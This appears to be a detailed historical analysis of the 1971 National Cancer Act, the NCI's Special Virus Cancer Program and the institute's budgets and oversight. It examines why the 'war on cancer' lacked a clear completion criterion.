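- **A national plan.** The country would have one comprehensive plan for conquering cancer.
- **More money.** The NCI's budget would rise from $230 million in fiscal year 1971 to $400 million the next year, and to between $800 million and $1 billion by 1976.

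"The earliest possible time" sounds urgent, but nobody could ever show that an agency had missed such a deadline.

Rettig gives good reasons to doubt that the recommendations came from a study of the science. In September 1970 only five members favored taking cancer research out of the NIH. Schmidt and Lasker persuaded the others, and the panel stopped voting and aimed for unanimity. Four members never attended a meeting. The panel did not consult the heads of the NIH or of the department above it, though it was proposing to take one of their institutes away. It set the budget figures by choosing suitable round numbers.

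The plan caused more trouble, because Sweek's staff wanted central direction while the panel's scientists wanted grants for researchers to pursue their own ideas. "We fudged the issue," one member said later. The scientists hurriedly assembled their half of the report, which named 103 promising areas of research in seven fields. NASA, by comparison, had chosen among three ways of reaching the Moon. The list gave administrators little idea of what to do first, though it may have been a fair picture of a young science.

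### Nixon's appeal to the atom and the Moon

Yarborough had lost his primary that spring, and in January 1971 Senator Edward Kennedy took over the subcommittee on health. Kennedy denied that he was running for president in 1972, but the White House did not believe him. Rettig told The Cancer Letter that Nixon "got deeply involved because of Kennedy."

Meanwhile, Nixon's budget officials asked the NIH how it would spend up to $100 million more on medical research. The NIH's director, Robert Marston, and his staff had nearly settled on $20 million for cancer, $20 million for heart disease and $60 million for everything else. The White House gave the whole sum to cancer. In his State of the Union address on January 22, Nixon asked for the extra $100 million to find a cure, and for the kind of "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon."

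Four weeks later Nixon qualified the comparison. In a message to Congress on health, he wrote that the space program had faced a technological challenge and had not needed new theoretical breakthroughs, but that most medical research did need them, and money and energy often could not force them. His science adviser, Edward David, told medical educators that results might take 10, 20 or even 50 years. When Nixon proposed his own cancer program in May, he warned of a wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration." People remember his line about the atom and the Moon better than these later warnings.

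### The fight over a NASA for cancer

On January 25 Kennedy and Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, introduced the Conquest of Cancer Act, which would create the separate agency. The bill gave the agency's head one year to produce a plan of measures, with cost estimates and "time schedules for the completion of such measures." This was the closest the main bills came to an Apollo-style timetable, but it would have scheduled only the work, because the bill did not say what the completed measures had to achieve.

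Supporters of a separate agency argued that there was too much bureaucracy above the NCI. Schmidt counted six officials above its director, from a deputy director of the NIH up to the secretary of health, education and welfare, and complained of long delays and unclear responsibility. Opponents replied that separation would cut cancer research off from the related sciences at the NIH that it drew on. They also predicted that advocates for every other disease would want their own agency. At the March hearings, the medical director of the American Heart Association said that his organization would favor the same arrangement for heart disease. James Shannon, a former director of the NIH, feared that "uncritical zealots" and publicity experts would set research priorities.

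Neither side had much evidence that moving an institute would speed up or slow down discovery, and both had interests to protect. Lasker's circle wanted control over how the money was spent, and the medical schools depended heavily on NIH grants, as Kennedy got their spokesman to admit.

In April the advice columnist Ann Landers asked her readers why a country that could put a man on the Moon could not find a cure for cancer, and told them to write to their senators. By mid-May the Senate had received an estimated 250,000 to 300,000 letters. Republicans who opposed the bill began to worry that they would appear to favor cancer. On May 11 Nixon proposed a cancer program that would stay inside the NIH but answer to him. Kennedy then agreed to let his provisions pass under the administration's bill number. The resulting bill created an independent agency "within" the NIH, and the Senate approved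 it in July by 79 votes to 1.

The House was less willing. Paul Rogers, a Florida Democrat who chaired its health subcommittee, held four weeks of hearings, at which a colleague called the independent agency within the NIH "a distinction without a difference." Rogers introduced a bill that left the NCI where it was but let its director send a budget request directly to the president. The bill also specified funding amounts for three years, which the Senate had not done. Under questioning, Schmidt conceded that Rogers had the better judgment on specifying them and said he did not object to requiring a national plan by law. The House passed a version of Rogers's bill in November by 350 votes to 5. The two chambers settled their differences in December, and Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on December 23, 1971.

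### What the Act ordered

The final law kept the NCI inside the NIH but gave it privileges that the other institutes lacked. Jonathan Rhoads, a surgeon who had served on the panel, described many of its provisions in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991), a set of anniversary statements by people who had created or run the program. Together with The Cancer Letter and the National Library of Medicine, he gives these main provisions:

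- **Funds:** $1.59 billion over three years.
- **Leadership:** a National Cancer Program under the director of the NCI, whom the president would now appoint.
- **Direct access to the president:** a three-person President's Cancer Panel that reported to him, and a budget request that went to him whole. Previously, officials at four or five levels could cut the request before he saw it.
- **Advice:** a National Cancer Advisory Board that could advise on all of the NCI's work. The council it replaced had dealt only with grants.
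- **Centers:** more comprehensive cancer centers, which would combine research, teaching and patient care. Rhoads mentions at least 15, up from three model centers, while the library gives a figure of 17.
- **Information and control:** an international data bank on cancer research, and a program to bring its results to patients.

Congress could check almost all of this by counting dollars, centers and appointments. The Act was much less definite about what they should accomplish. Its stated purpose was to enlarge the powers of the NCI and the NIH to advance the national effort against cancer, which had no defined end point. Vincent DeVita, who ran the NCI in the 1980s, noted in his anniversary statement that the Act called for a network to reduce the incidence of cancer, the illness it causes and deaths from it, "in so far as feasible." Statisticians can measure all three, but the Act set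 no target for how far any of them had to fall.

The Act therefore did not say what would count as victory, who would judge it, when it was due, or what should happen to the NCI afterward. The funding ran out after three years, so Congress would have to revisit the program, but it would have no agreed standard for deciding whether to stop.

Congress had a usable target. Farber told the Senate that doctors could raise the cure rate from a third of patients to half if every patient got the early diagnosis and treatment already offered at the best centers. Rogers repeated these figures when he opened the House hearings. Doctors often counted patients who survived five years as cured, so officials could have tracked progress toward one half. Congress did not adopt this target, probably because nobody would describe a disease that still kills half its patients as conquered. Nixon's own anniversary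 statement suggests this too, since he reported that more than half of patients now survived five years but still wrote of the conquest of cancer as a future victory, perhaps before the end of the century.

### The hope of a cure by 1976

The Act contained no target date, but the public had heard one, 1976. After the advertisement, Yarborough took up the date in March 1970, telling the Senate that his panel would recommend what was needed to achieve cures for the major forms of cancer by 1976. His goal was closer to a completion criterion than anything in the Act, although he did not say which forms were major. At Quinn's request, John Rooney, a New York congressman known for cutting budgets, introduced a resolution that made the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976." Both chambers adopted it unanimously that summer, but it only expressed the opinion of Congress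 and had no legal force. At the signing ceremony, according to The Cancer Letter, some congressmen were still seriously discussing a cure by July 4, 1976.

The panel's report did not promise a cure by 1976, and it warned against underestimating how difficult cancer would be to eliminate. DeVita later wrote that the date had attracted lay supporters of the Act but was "too optimistic, and everyone knew that." Yet Rettig found that nobody in Congress, the NCI, the American Cancer Society, the panel or the scientific community spoke up to call Rooney's resolution preposterous. They all stood to gain from it without having to answer for it. Nixon remembered "high hopes" of soon finding a complete cure.

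The target date of July 4, 1976 was plainly too early, because it came only four and a half years after Nixon signed the Act. If a cure means that patients survive for five years, even a perfect drug discovered on the day of the signing could not have been shown to cure anyone by then. Researchers would also have needed time to find the drug and test its safety.

### The objection that the science was not ready

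Many scientists thought that the comparison with Apollo and the bomb was wrong from the start. Their objection ran roughly as follows:

1. The people who built the bomb and the Moon rocket already had the basic science they needed.
2. Cancer researchers had no comparable understanding of cancer.
3. Nobody could predict which research would supply that understanding, or when.
4. So nobody could draw up a schedule for conquering cancer.

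Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, compared an all-out search for a cure to trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Arthur Upton, who ran the NCI from 1977 to 1979, often had to explain why the War on Cancer had moved more slowly than the two earlier projects. In his 1991 anniversary statement, he called both of them "essentially engineering efforts." He wrote that their science was advanced enough for planners to schedule the work in detail, but that no one could specify in advance the research cancer still required. Craig Thompson, then president of Memorial Sloan Kettering, made the same contrast in the cancer center's *Mission Possible?*, written for the Act's 50th anniversary, saying that NASA had "all the necessary physics knowledge in hand."

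Upton and Thompson were speaking after the fact, and Upton was defending a program he had led, but others had made the same argument before the law passed. John Cooper, the president of the Association of American Medical Colleges, told the Senate in March 1971 that cancer researchers lacked the kind of understanding on which the space program and the Manhattan Project had been based. In September, Howard Hiatt, a professor of medicine at Harvard, repeated a warning he had first published in 1966, that the gaps in knowledge about cells made an indiscriminate crash program "senseless."

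Upton and Thompson overstate their claim about the earlier projects. The plutonium gun failed, and in 1962 Kennedy heard doubts about weightlessness and the Moon's surface, so it is hard to believe that either the Manhattan Project or Apollo could have scheduled all its work in detail at the outset.

Their gaps were of a different kind, however. Physicists knew from theory which quantities to measure. Cancer researchers had much less to guide them. According to the panel's own scientific report, they had proof that viruses cause cancer in animals but only hypotheses about humans. They hoped to turn the immune system against tumors, yet one part of the immune response might attack a tumor while another part protected it. Researchers who did not know whether a treatment would help or harm could not sensibly predict when they would have a cure. If "the basic science they needed" means a working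 theory rather than complete knowledge, the scientists' comparison is sound.

Some evidence also supported the claim that discovery is unpredictable. At the March hearings a senator asked whether Apollo's budget and ten years of work would have conquered cancer. Marston answered "absolutely no," because officials would have put the money into what now looked like the wrong areas. This did not prove that they would choose badly again in 1971. Directed medical research had also sometimes worked. During the Second World War, a coordinated program developed drugs against malaria. The scientists could show that a date for conquering cancer would be a guess, but their case against any central direction was weaker.

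Their argument also did not show that the government should spend less. Cooper wanted a cancer program as large as the one the panel had proposed, as long as it stayed in the NIH. Rettig reports that many scientists privately doubted that any great advance was near, but the bill's opponents did not press the point in the Senate hearings. They seem to have decided that it was politically impossible to oppose higher spending on cancer. More money for cancer had also usually meant more for the rest of medical research.

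### The advocates' reply

Schmidt told the Senate that critics had misunderstood the comparison with Apollo, which was about the program's organization and not the science. He said the cancer program, like NASA, needed independence in management, planning and budgeting, and in judging its own progress. This was a fair answer to Spiegelman, since a program can have a strong director before the basic science is understood. But NASA's independence was useful partly because its managers could judge any proposal by whether it would help to land a man on the moon by the end of the decade. An equally independent director of cancer research would have had 103 promising areas and no comparable test for choosing among them. And if the agency could both interpret its goal and judge its own progress, outsiders would have had trouble telling whether it was succeeding.

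Farber replied more convincingly that doctors do not have to understand a disease to cure it. "We cannot wait for full understanding," he told the House, because 325,000 patients would die that year. Vaccination had worked long before anyone could explain it, and doctors still did not know exactly how aspirin worked. In his own field, drugs were prolonging the lives of children with leukemia although nobody knew what caused most cases. These examples weaken the view that treatment has to wait for theory, but they do not support the 1976 date, because people who find remedies by trial and error cannot say when they will find the next one.

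The two sides may have been closer in private than the hearings suggested. Memorial Sloan Kettering quotes Schmidt as recalling in 1995 that "we clearly needed fundamental basic research" before anyone could hope to cure such diseases. The panel's report had also asked for generous grants for independent research. Thompson now prefers to call the Act an investment that has brought benefits over time, often in ways nobody foresaw. That description fits the state of the science in 1971 better than the comparison with a Moon landing, but it doesn't provide a target date like the one in Lasker's advertisement.

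## The search for a human cancer virus, 1964 to 1980

The NCI's Special Virus Cancer Program had a much more definite aim than the conquest of cancer. Its scientists hoped to find a virus that causes cancer in people and then make a vaccine against it. They had been at work for seven years when Nixon signed the National Cancer Act. The next day, December 24, 1971, Nicholas Wade described the program in *Science* as a uniquely ambitious attempt to aim basic research at a specific goal (Wade, 1971). He noted that its managers relied heavily on planning techniques from space and military programs.

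A working vaccine would have made a good completion criterion, because doctors could have tested whether vaccinated people got a particular cancer less often. But nobody had yet found a virus to vaccinate against.

### The evidence for a virus

In 1911 Peyton Rous showed that a virus could pass tumors from one chicken to another, but few cancer researchers took much interest until 1953, when other laboratories confirmed Ludwik Gross's finding that a virus caused leukemia in mice. Researchers soon found more such viruses, one of which produced 23 types of tumor in hamsters. If viruses also caused human cancers, a vaccine might prevent them. Carl Baker recounts this reasoning in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*. He helped plan the program and later directed the NCI, so he was not a neutral historian.

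The polio vaccine had also raised expectations, because polio campaigners had produced it much sooner than most experts predicted. Many polio virologists then needed a new problem to work on. Robin Scheffler, whose book *A Contagious Cause* (2019) is a main history of the search, told the Cancer History Project that he had looked for a discovery that persuaded scientists to support such an expensive program and never found one. He compared the program to a moonshot "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there," because for every advocate of human cancer viruses there were several prominent skeptics.

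In July 1964 the NCI's director, Kenneth Endicott, asked for permission to seek an extra $10 million from Congress. His memo, which Baker reprints, listed many suggestive findings. Using electron microscopes, NCI scientists had seen virus-like particles in the blood of 8 of about 50 children with acute leukemia, and in none of 86 healthy people. But a status report the year before had given a higher share, about a third of 51 leukemia cases. Experts could also disagree about whether a speck in an image was a virus. Endicott also mentioned three children who had developed leukemia within months of a dog bite, although none of the dogs had the disease.

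Two weeks before Endicott's memo, Robert Miller, who ran the NCI's epidemiology branch, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that studies of patients had found no convincing sign that leukemia spread like a virus. Baker later conceded that Miller's point had received too little attention. The NCI committed nearly all of the $10 million in the program's first year, but only one of its 48 contracts, worth $31,000, was for epidemiology.

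### The convergence technique

Once Congress had approved the money, Endicott told Baker and Louis Carrese, an NCI planner, to plan how to spend it. They and the virologist Frank Rauscher shut themselves away for three weeks in September 1964. Engineers on the Polaris missile program already used network charts, which show a project's tasks and which ones must be finished before others can start. Missile engineers can list most of their tasks in advance, but a researcher's next task often depends on the last result. *The Convergence Technique* (Carrese and Baker, 1967) therefore adapted the charts to research by arranging projects in the order that scientific logic required and matching them with the resources they would need.

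For the virus program, which at first covered only leukemia, the planners began by writing down their main assumption. At least one virus, they supposed, was indispensable in causing at least one kind of human leukemia, and it stayed in the patient's body. They then divided the work into four phases:

1. Find candidate viruses and show that they could reproduce in some laboratory system.
2. Produce large amounts of purified virus, and of antibodies for detecting it.
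3. Establish that the virus caused leukemia in people, and develop a vaccine or some other means of control.
4. Test the vaccine or other measures in field trials.

One line on the chart followed the science, and a parallel line covered the production and quality control of viruses and vaccines. Arrows showed where one group needed another's results or materials. At "decision points," managers had to decide whether to move to the next step. For each one, the planners specified the criteria for going ahead and the information needed to apply them. In 1965 they added "monitoring points," at which managers would periodically ask whether the program itself needed changing.

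This was a sensible way to discover what was missing. For example, laboratories needed reliable cell cultures in which to grow viruses, but about one in four of the 102 samples an NCI contractor tested in 1963 was contaminated. No single laboratory could easily solve that problem for the whole field.

The chart was less useful for deciding whether a human cancer virus existed. Ray Bryan, who chaired the NCI's earlier task force on cancer viruses, had warned in 1963 that several years without success would not prove that human leukemia had no viral cause, and would only call for "a reevaluation." Another member, Frank Horsfall, doubted that any satisfactory system existed for discovering unknown things. Bryan's logic was sound, but it left the program with a clear criterion for success and none for failure. Endicott had expected task forces like Bryan's to finish in about three to five years.

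Baker told skeptics that cancer killed too many people for scientists to wait until they agreed. According to Scheffler, Baker would stand up at meetings and count off the deaths from different cancers in the past few minutes. He wanted the NCI to prepare for every stage at once, from discovery to mass production. In the mid-1970s, according to The Cancer Letter, the institute planned to produce a candidate human leukemia virus in quantity while still paying other laboratories to confirm the find, which turned out to be mistaken.

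The Manhattan Project had taken a similar risk when it built plutonium reactors before anyone had a workable design for a plutonium bomb. But one set of measurements at Los Alamos was enough to rule out a design, while a cancer virologist who found nothing in one culture could always try another culture, animal or kind of tumor.

### Contracts and the Zinder report

The NCI paid for most of this work through contracts. Scientists applying for an ordinary NIH grant propose their own research, and a panel of other scientists rates it. Under a contract, the government specifies the research or materials it wants and its staff manage the work. Baker argued that the program needed contracts because one laboratory often depended on what another produced. Contracts were also subject to less outside review, because the law required the NCI's advisory council to approve every grant but not every contract.

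Scientists outside the program complained, and in 1973 the National Cancer Advisory Board, which had replaced the council, appointed a committee under the geneticist Norton Zinder to review it. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* describes the committee's findings in March 1974. The program spent $42 million, roughly a tenth of the NCI's budget, on 131 contracts in fiscal year 1972. The contracts averaged about $320,000 each, while NIH grants in virology averaged about $60,000. The program spent nearly as much as the $58 million the whole NIH gave in grants for cancer-related virology, but it supported only a small fraction of the scientists in the field.

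The committee especially criticized how the NCI awarded the money. Contract reviewers generally held generous contracts themselves, and until June 1973 they had often sat on the committees that reviewed their own contracts. Renewal was almost automatic, which the committee thought partly explained the poor quality of some of the research. Qualified scientists outside the program could not always get the viruses and other materials it produced. The committee also complained that since 1964 the program's targets had become "fuzzy" while its funds kept growing, so that the program seemed to have become "an end in itself."

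Even so, Zinder's committee thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers and that the amount of money was appropriate. It recommended that the NCI end all the existing contracts within three years, open the program to competition and bring in reviewers mostly from outside the institute. The advisory board adopted the recommendations.

In a reply published by the Cancer History Project (1974), the program's leaders said that 14 reviewers voted on each project by secret ballot, and that they had never expected a quick solution. They agreed to create a new review committee with outsiders in the majority at every meeting. They also cited 1,183 publications in a single year. Baker's history counts 604 for that year, about half of them still in press, so the number is uncertain, and even an accurate count would not measure progress toward a vaccine.

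### How the program ended

Nobody formally declared that the search had failed. Around 1976 the program's head, John Moloney, convinced most of the advisory board of its value, and The Cancer Letter reported only one dissenter. But the NCI's budget was no longer growing faster than inflation, and Moloney's program became the main target for cuts. In January 1978 the NCI's new director, Arthur Upton, moved him to another post, according to The Cancer Letter's *Moloney Out As Viral Oncology Chief, Names "Acting Assistant Director" Of NCI* (1978).

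Upton also decided to phase out contracts for basic research. The Cancer Letter's *Virology Contract Phaseout To Cut $5 Million In FY 1980* reports that the program's contract funds peaked at about $44 million in 1975 and were due to fall to $27 million by 1980, and that some contracts would run until 1982. Many of the scientists could apply for grants instead, and the NCI branch that took over the work was already spending $37.5 million on grants in 1979.

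Scheffler's claim that the program was bigger than the Human Genome Project looks doubtful if he means money. Even sixteen years of contracts at the 1975 peak would have cost about $700 million, which is probably still less than the genome project's $2.7 billion after adjusting for inflation.

Critics of the contracts now argued that the program had done its job, because it had built a field with enough good researchers to compete for grants. Gregory O'Conor, who ran the NCI division responsible for the program, said the work had changed from looking for a virus to studying how cancer develops. These were reasonable grounds for closing the program, but they had little to do with its founders' goal of making a vaccine.

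### What the program paid for

Baker said in a 1996 interview, published by The Cancer Letter, that NCI scientists and the researchers they funded had identified over 200 viruses that cause cancer in animals, but that only two or three were established as causes of human cancer. Scheffler's list of human cancer viruses is a little longer and includes the Epstein-Barr virus, hepatitis B, papilloma viruses and the human leukemia viruses found by Robert Gallo and others at the NCI. Gallo's group reported the first of these leukemia viruses in 1980. It causes a rare leukemia in adults, so the planners' assumption was literally true, but they had hoped to prevent the common leukemia of childhood.

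The program's most important scientific contribution was to the genetics of cancer. Some of its participants found mutants of Rous's chicken virus that multiplied at both 34°C and 41°C but turned cells cancerous only at the lower temperature. The virus therefore did not need its cancer-causing ability to reproduce, and further work traced that ability to a single gene, *src*.

In 1969 Robert Huebner, one of the virologists who had planned the search, and George Todaro proposed that all cells inherit oncogenes, which are usually switched off. Radiation, chemicals or aging might switch them on. *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) connects this idea to the facilities the NCI had built for its vaccine effort. The theory was awkward for the program, because if people inherit the cause of cancer, there may be no infection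 for an ordinary vaccine to prevent.

Huebner thought that some of these genes had originally come from viruses. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus later showed that the genes are a normal part of our chromosomes, and won a Nobel Prize in 1989. Baker says their work relied on additional tools, and he does not claim that the program's contracts paid for it. But he does say that the program supplied cell cultures, antibodies and purified viruses to researchers, including some who worked on grants. It also distributed large amounts of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies the genetic material of some tumor viruses into DNA and became a basic tool for copying genes.

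HIV belongs to the same family of viruses, the retroviruses, so this work was useful when AIDS appeared. Doctors first recognized the disease from their patients' unusual illnesses, though, so Baker goes too far when he writes that the program "provided the basis for the discovery of AIDS." He quotes two scientists in support. Stephen O'Brien of the NCI said the program had paid for the knowledge that let researchers recognize a virus as the cause. Anthony Fauci, who directed another NIH institute, credited earlier research on viral and cellular genes but did not mention the program in the passage Baker quotes.

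### Whether the by-products excuse the missed target

In 1982 James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, told NCI director Vincent DeVita that the public was wrong to consider the program a failure. He thought the oncogene discoveries showed that the institute had spent the money well. Scheffler also believes that without the NCI's support, scientists would have taken much longer to connect retroviruses with the genetics of cancer.

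That may be true, but any large research program produces something useful. To show that the money was well spent, the program's defenders would have to compare its results with what the same scientists, or others, could have done with grants. The comparison favors the program most clearly on materials and screening. Zinder's committee, which was critical of the program, said much of this work was absolutely necessary and could never have competed for grants. The case is weaker for basic research, because the NIH was already funding a great deal of cancer virology through grants, and the committee thought the lack of competition had damaged the program's own research.

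By-products are also a poor basis for holding managers to account, because people choose which ones to count after the fact. If any valuable discovery could make up for the missing vaccine, almost no program could fail. Endicott had asked for the money because it might help prevent a lethal disease. The 1964 plan's main objective was a vaccine, and it treated research valued mainly for basic knowledge as supplementary. Moloney's 1979 statement about the program, "We never looked at it as directed research," is hard to reconcile with that plan.

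Even a cancer vaccine might not have counted as success. According to Scheffler, at a meeting that Upton called in 1978, the Nobel laureates David Baltimore and Baruch Blumberg argued about a vaccine against hepatitis B, a virus that researchers were beginning to link to liver cancer. Baltimore thought that researchers first needed to know how the virus caused cancer. Blumberg replied that doctors often developed vaccines without such knowledge. In Scheffler's paraphrase, Baltimore ended the exchange by saying that even preventing every case of liver cancer in sub-Saharan Africa would not fulfill their mandate to deal with cancer at home. The hepatitis B vaccine later became one of the most effective ways of preventing cancer.

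The strongest defense of the program's managers is that they followed the evidence. It would have been worse to keep pursuing a vaccine against a common leukemia virus after their own scientists had found a better explanation. But a program that changes its target needs a new agreement with its funders. The monitoring points on Baker and Carrese's chart were meant for this kind of decision. Soon after 1969, the NCI could have told Congress that the search for an infection was becoming a study of genes, and asked for money on that basis.

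## Money and oversight under the National Cancer Act

The virus program could grow as it did because Congress was rapidly enlarging the whole NCI budget. According to Rettig, Congress appropriated $233 million for fiscal year 1971 and $379 million for 1972, an increase of more than 60%. By 1976 the appropriation was $762 million, not far below the $800 million to $1 billion that the Panel of Consultants had picked as a round number.

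The figures below for 1971 to 1977 are Rettig's, and the rest come from the National Cancer Institute's *Comparison of the Professional Judgment Budget, President's Budget, and Enacted Appropriations*. The third column adjusts for consumer price inflation. The fourth adjusts for the government's index of biomedical research costs, based on figures for the whole NIH in the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). Those figures start in 1996. The table leaves out later adjustments, such as the automatic cuts that took about $255 million from the NCI in 2013.

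| Fiscal year | Appropriation | 2024 dollars, consumer prices | 2024 dollars, research costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $233 million | $1.8 billion | – |
| 1973 | $492 million | $3.5 billion | – |
| 1975 | $692 million | $4.0 billion | – |
| 1977 | $815 million | $4.2 billion | – |
| 1980 | $1,000 million | $3.8 billion | – |
| 1983 | $988 million | $3.1 billion | – |
| 1990 | $1,664 million | $4.0 billion | – |
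| 1998 | $2,547 million | $4.9 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 2003 | $4,622 million | $7.9 billion | $8.5 billion |
| 2015 | $4,950 million | $6.6 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 2023 | $7,320 million | $7.5 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 2025 | $7,224 million | $7.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| 2026 | $7,352 million | – | $7.0 billion |

The NCI's appropriation reached $1 billion in 1980 and then stayed just below that for three years while prices kept rising. By 1983 the NCI could buy about a quarter less than in 1977, and it did not make up the loss until about 1992.

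The NCI's next big increase was part of a wider expansion of the NIH, whose budget Congress and two presidents doubled from $13.7 billion to $27.2 billion between 1998 and 2003. The NCI's appropriation rose by 81%, less than the NIH's overall budget. Research costs then rose faster than the NCI's budget for more than a decade. Increases from 2016 to 2023 recovered much of the loss, but in 2026 the NCI could still buy about 18% less research than in 2003. For the NIH as a whole, the shortfall was 10.3%.

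### The budgets of 2025 and 2026

Congress kept the National Cancer Institute's appropriation for 2025 at the 2024 level. For 2026, President Donald Trump proposed $4.53 billion, a cut of 37.3% according to the institute's budget document. Congress instead raised the appropriation by 1.8%.

The NIH can fund fewer new grants even when its appropriation holds steady. In 2025 it began paying for many grants entirely in advance instead of year by year, so each of these grants used up more of that year's money. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agency expected to make 6,095 new competitive awards in 2025, down from 10,086 in 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that the NIH had committed $8 billion less between February and June 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The agency caught up by the end of the fiscal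 year.

The president has requested $7.353 billion for 2027, almost exactly the 2026 amount. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its health funding bill on November 16. Congress has until December 11 to finish the 2027 budget or extend current funding, according to the Association of American Cancer Institutes' *AACI Public Policy Roundup* (2026).

### How the bypass budget works

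The NCI's director makes a separate request each year, which people in Washington call the bypass budget because it bypasses the officials above the institute. Its formal name is the Professional Judgment Budget. The process has four steps:

1. Usually more than a year before the fiscal year begins, the director works out what the National Cancer Institute calls the "optimum funding needed to advance cancer research."
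2. The director sends this request straight to the president and Congress. The heads of the NIH and its parent department may comment on it but cannot change it.
3. The White House budget office prepares the president's own proposal for the NCI, which is nearly always lower.
4. Congress considers both figures, holds hearings and decides on the appropriation.

The director can therefore publicly say how much money the institute wants, but neither the president nor Congress has to provide it. The National Cancer Institute's records show how the three figures compare in selected years.

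| Fiscal year | Director's request | President's request | Appropriation | Share of director's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | $948 million | $688 million | $815 million | 86% |
| 1985 | $1,189 million | $916 million | $1,184 million | almost 100% |
| 1995 | $3,600 million | $1,968 million | $2,135 million | 59% |
| 2003 | $5,690 million | $4,674 million | $4,622 million | 81% |
| 2017 | $5,453 million | $5,894 million | $5,689 million | 104% |
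| 2020 | $6,522 million | $5,247 million | $6,440 million | 99% |
| 2026 | $11,466 million | $4,531 million | $7,352 million | 64% |

In 1985 Congress ignored the president's figure and gave almost exactly what the director had asked for. That is the best example of the bypass budget working as intended, although the figures alone cannot show that the request persuaded anyone. Ten years later Congress stayed close to the president's figure, and the director's request seems to have made little difference.

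In 1976 Congress appropriated about 85% of what the director requested. The total in the same records is higher than the request because it includes three extra months of money, provided while the government moved the start of its fiscal year from July to October. The National Cancer Institute's *Historical Budget Information* lists those months separately.

### Whether a request can be too high or too low

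The National Cancer Institute's director asked for $3.64 billion for 1996 but only $2.70 billion for 1998, about a quarter less, although cancer had not become that much easier to conquer. The lower request may have been more realistic politically, but neither was an estimate of what it would cost to conquer cancer, so nobody could say which was closer to the amount needed.

The *NCI Fiscal Year 2026 Professional Judgment Budget Proposal*, for example, starts with the president's proposal for the previous year, $9.287 billion, which counted some money that the records above leave out. It then adds $2.179 billion, including $534 million for treatment research, $479 million for cancer biology and $457 million for detection and diagnosis. The rest is for prevention, public health and training. Congress can see from this where the extra money would go, but not how much closer it would bring the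 country to conquering cancer.

Benno Schmidt, who had led the Panel of Consultants, admitted to the president in 1977 that nobody could yet say when the country would conquer cancer or how much it would cost. NASA's cost estimates for the Moon landing were rough, but critics could compare them with the final cost.

People can still judge a budget request in more limited ways. For 2009, the National Cancer Institute's *Budget and Research Priorities* asked for $6 billion to speed up progress and estimated that continuing the institute's current work would cost $5.2 billion. An accountant could check the second figure by adding up existing grants and allowing for inflation. The appropriation was $4.97 billion, less than the NCI said it needed just to maintain that work, not counting any emergency money from that year's economic stimulus law. The institute also said that it had lost 21% of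 its purchasing power since 2004, but the price figures that the Congressional Research Service now uses imply a loss of about 13%.

Congress can also ask whether the next $100 million would do more good in cancer research or heart research. That is hard to answer, but no harder than for other medical spending, and it doesn't require anyone to define the conquest of cancer. But Congress cannot establish that a larger request is enough. The Cancer Letter's *Bypass Budget Calls for 7% More in 2017—and Doubling by 2026* (2015) reports that the NCI asked that year for 7% more in 2017 and a doubling of its budget by 2026. The request matched the recommendations of the American Association for Cancer Research, whose members include many of the scientists who compete for the money. By 2026 Congress had raised the appropriation by only about half. No one can say how much this will delay the conquest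 of cancer, though scientists can list the grants that went unfunded as a result.

### Where the money went

Most of the National Cancer Institute's money pays for grants and contracts at universities, hospitals and other outside institutions. Its own laboratories receive 18%, according to the *NCI Budget Fact Book*. In the 1970s the institute expanded its network of cancer centers and revived a cancer control program, which was supposed to bring proven methods to ordinary doctors. The control program's budget rose from $5 million in 1973 to $34 million in 1974.

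Rettig calculates that the NCI's share of the money for the NIH's research institutes rose from 19.7% in 1971 to 34.6% in 1976. Over the same period, funding for the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, the institute most closely associated with basic biology, rose from $160 million to $187 million, which was a decrease after inflation. Biologists looking for grants therefore had good reason to explain how their work might bear on cancer.

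Vincent DeVita later wrote in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* that at one point in the 1980s the NCI had about 25% of the NIH's budget but supported 50% of the molecular biology research in the United States. Molecular biology, the study of how genes and proteins work inside cells, made the discovery of oncogenes possible.

DeVita cited no evidence for the 50% figure, and he was praising an institute he had run. The figure also depends on what counts as molecular biology. For it to be right, the NCI would have had to spend at least three times as large a share of its budget on the field as the rest of the NIH did, and more if organizations outside the NIH paid for some of the research. That seems high, since other parts of the NIH also existed to support basic biology. The NCI is more likely to have been the field's largest single supporter than to have paid for half of it.

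The broad goal made this spending easy to justify. Cancer begins with changes inside cells, so almost any study of how cells grow could count as part of the national effort against it. DeVita recalled that in the early 1980s NCI officials told Congress that they were supporting a great deal of basic research in prevention, and that "it was called molecular biology." A member of Congress who took prevention to mean less smoking and fewer dangerous chemicals might reasonably have found this answer unsatisfactory. But it was defensible, because the Act did not say which kinds of prevention research counted. The NCI's budget can extend even further, and in 2025 it included $257 million for AIDS.

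Jonathan Rhoads, who chaired the National Cancer Advisory Board, recalled that many people feared the NCI would waste its money on endless hit-or-miss drug trials. He was pleased that most of it had gone into understanding how cancer starts and spreads. Mary Lasker would probably have objected to that emphasis. James Holland, a cancer specialist who advised her, told Retro Report that she almost exploded and replied, "What we need is medicine for the people," when he recommended more basic science.

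The scientists were probably right to put so much into basic research, given how little anyone understood about cancer in 1971. It is less clear that Congress had agreed to this. Kennedy had told NASA that work unrelated to the Moon landing was secondary, but under the Cancer Act no one had to prove that a study of yeast or bacteria was essential to curing patients.

### The advisory board and the president's panel

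The National Cancer Advisory Board reviewed the NCI's budget every year and looked into its contracts, but the President's Cancer Panel did more to set the program's direction in its first five years.

Nixon made Schmidt the panel's first chairman, although Schmidt had strongly opposed creating it. According to Rettig, Schmidt helped choose the first members of the advisory board, then acted for them in firing the NCI's director, Carl Baker, and replacing him with Frank Rauscher in 1972. A former member of the board said two years later that Schmidt was the real head of the program and Rauscher its executive director.

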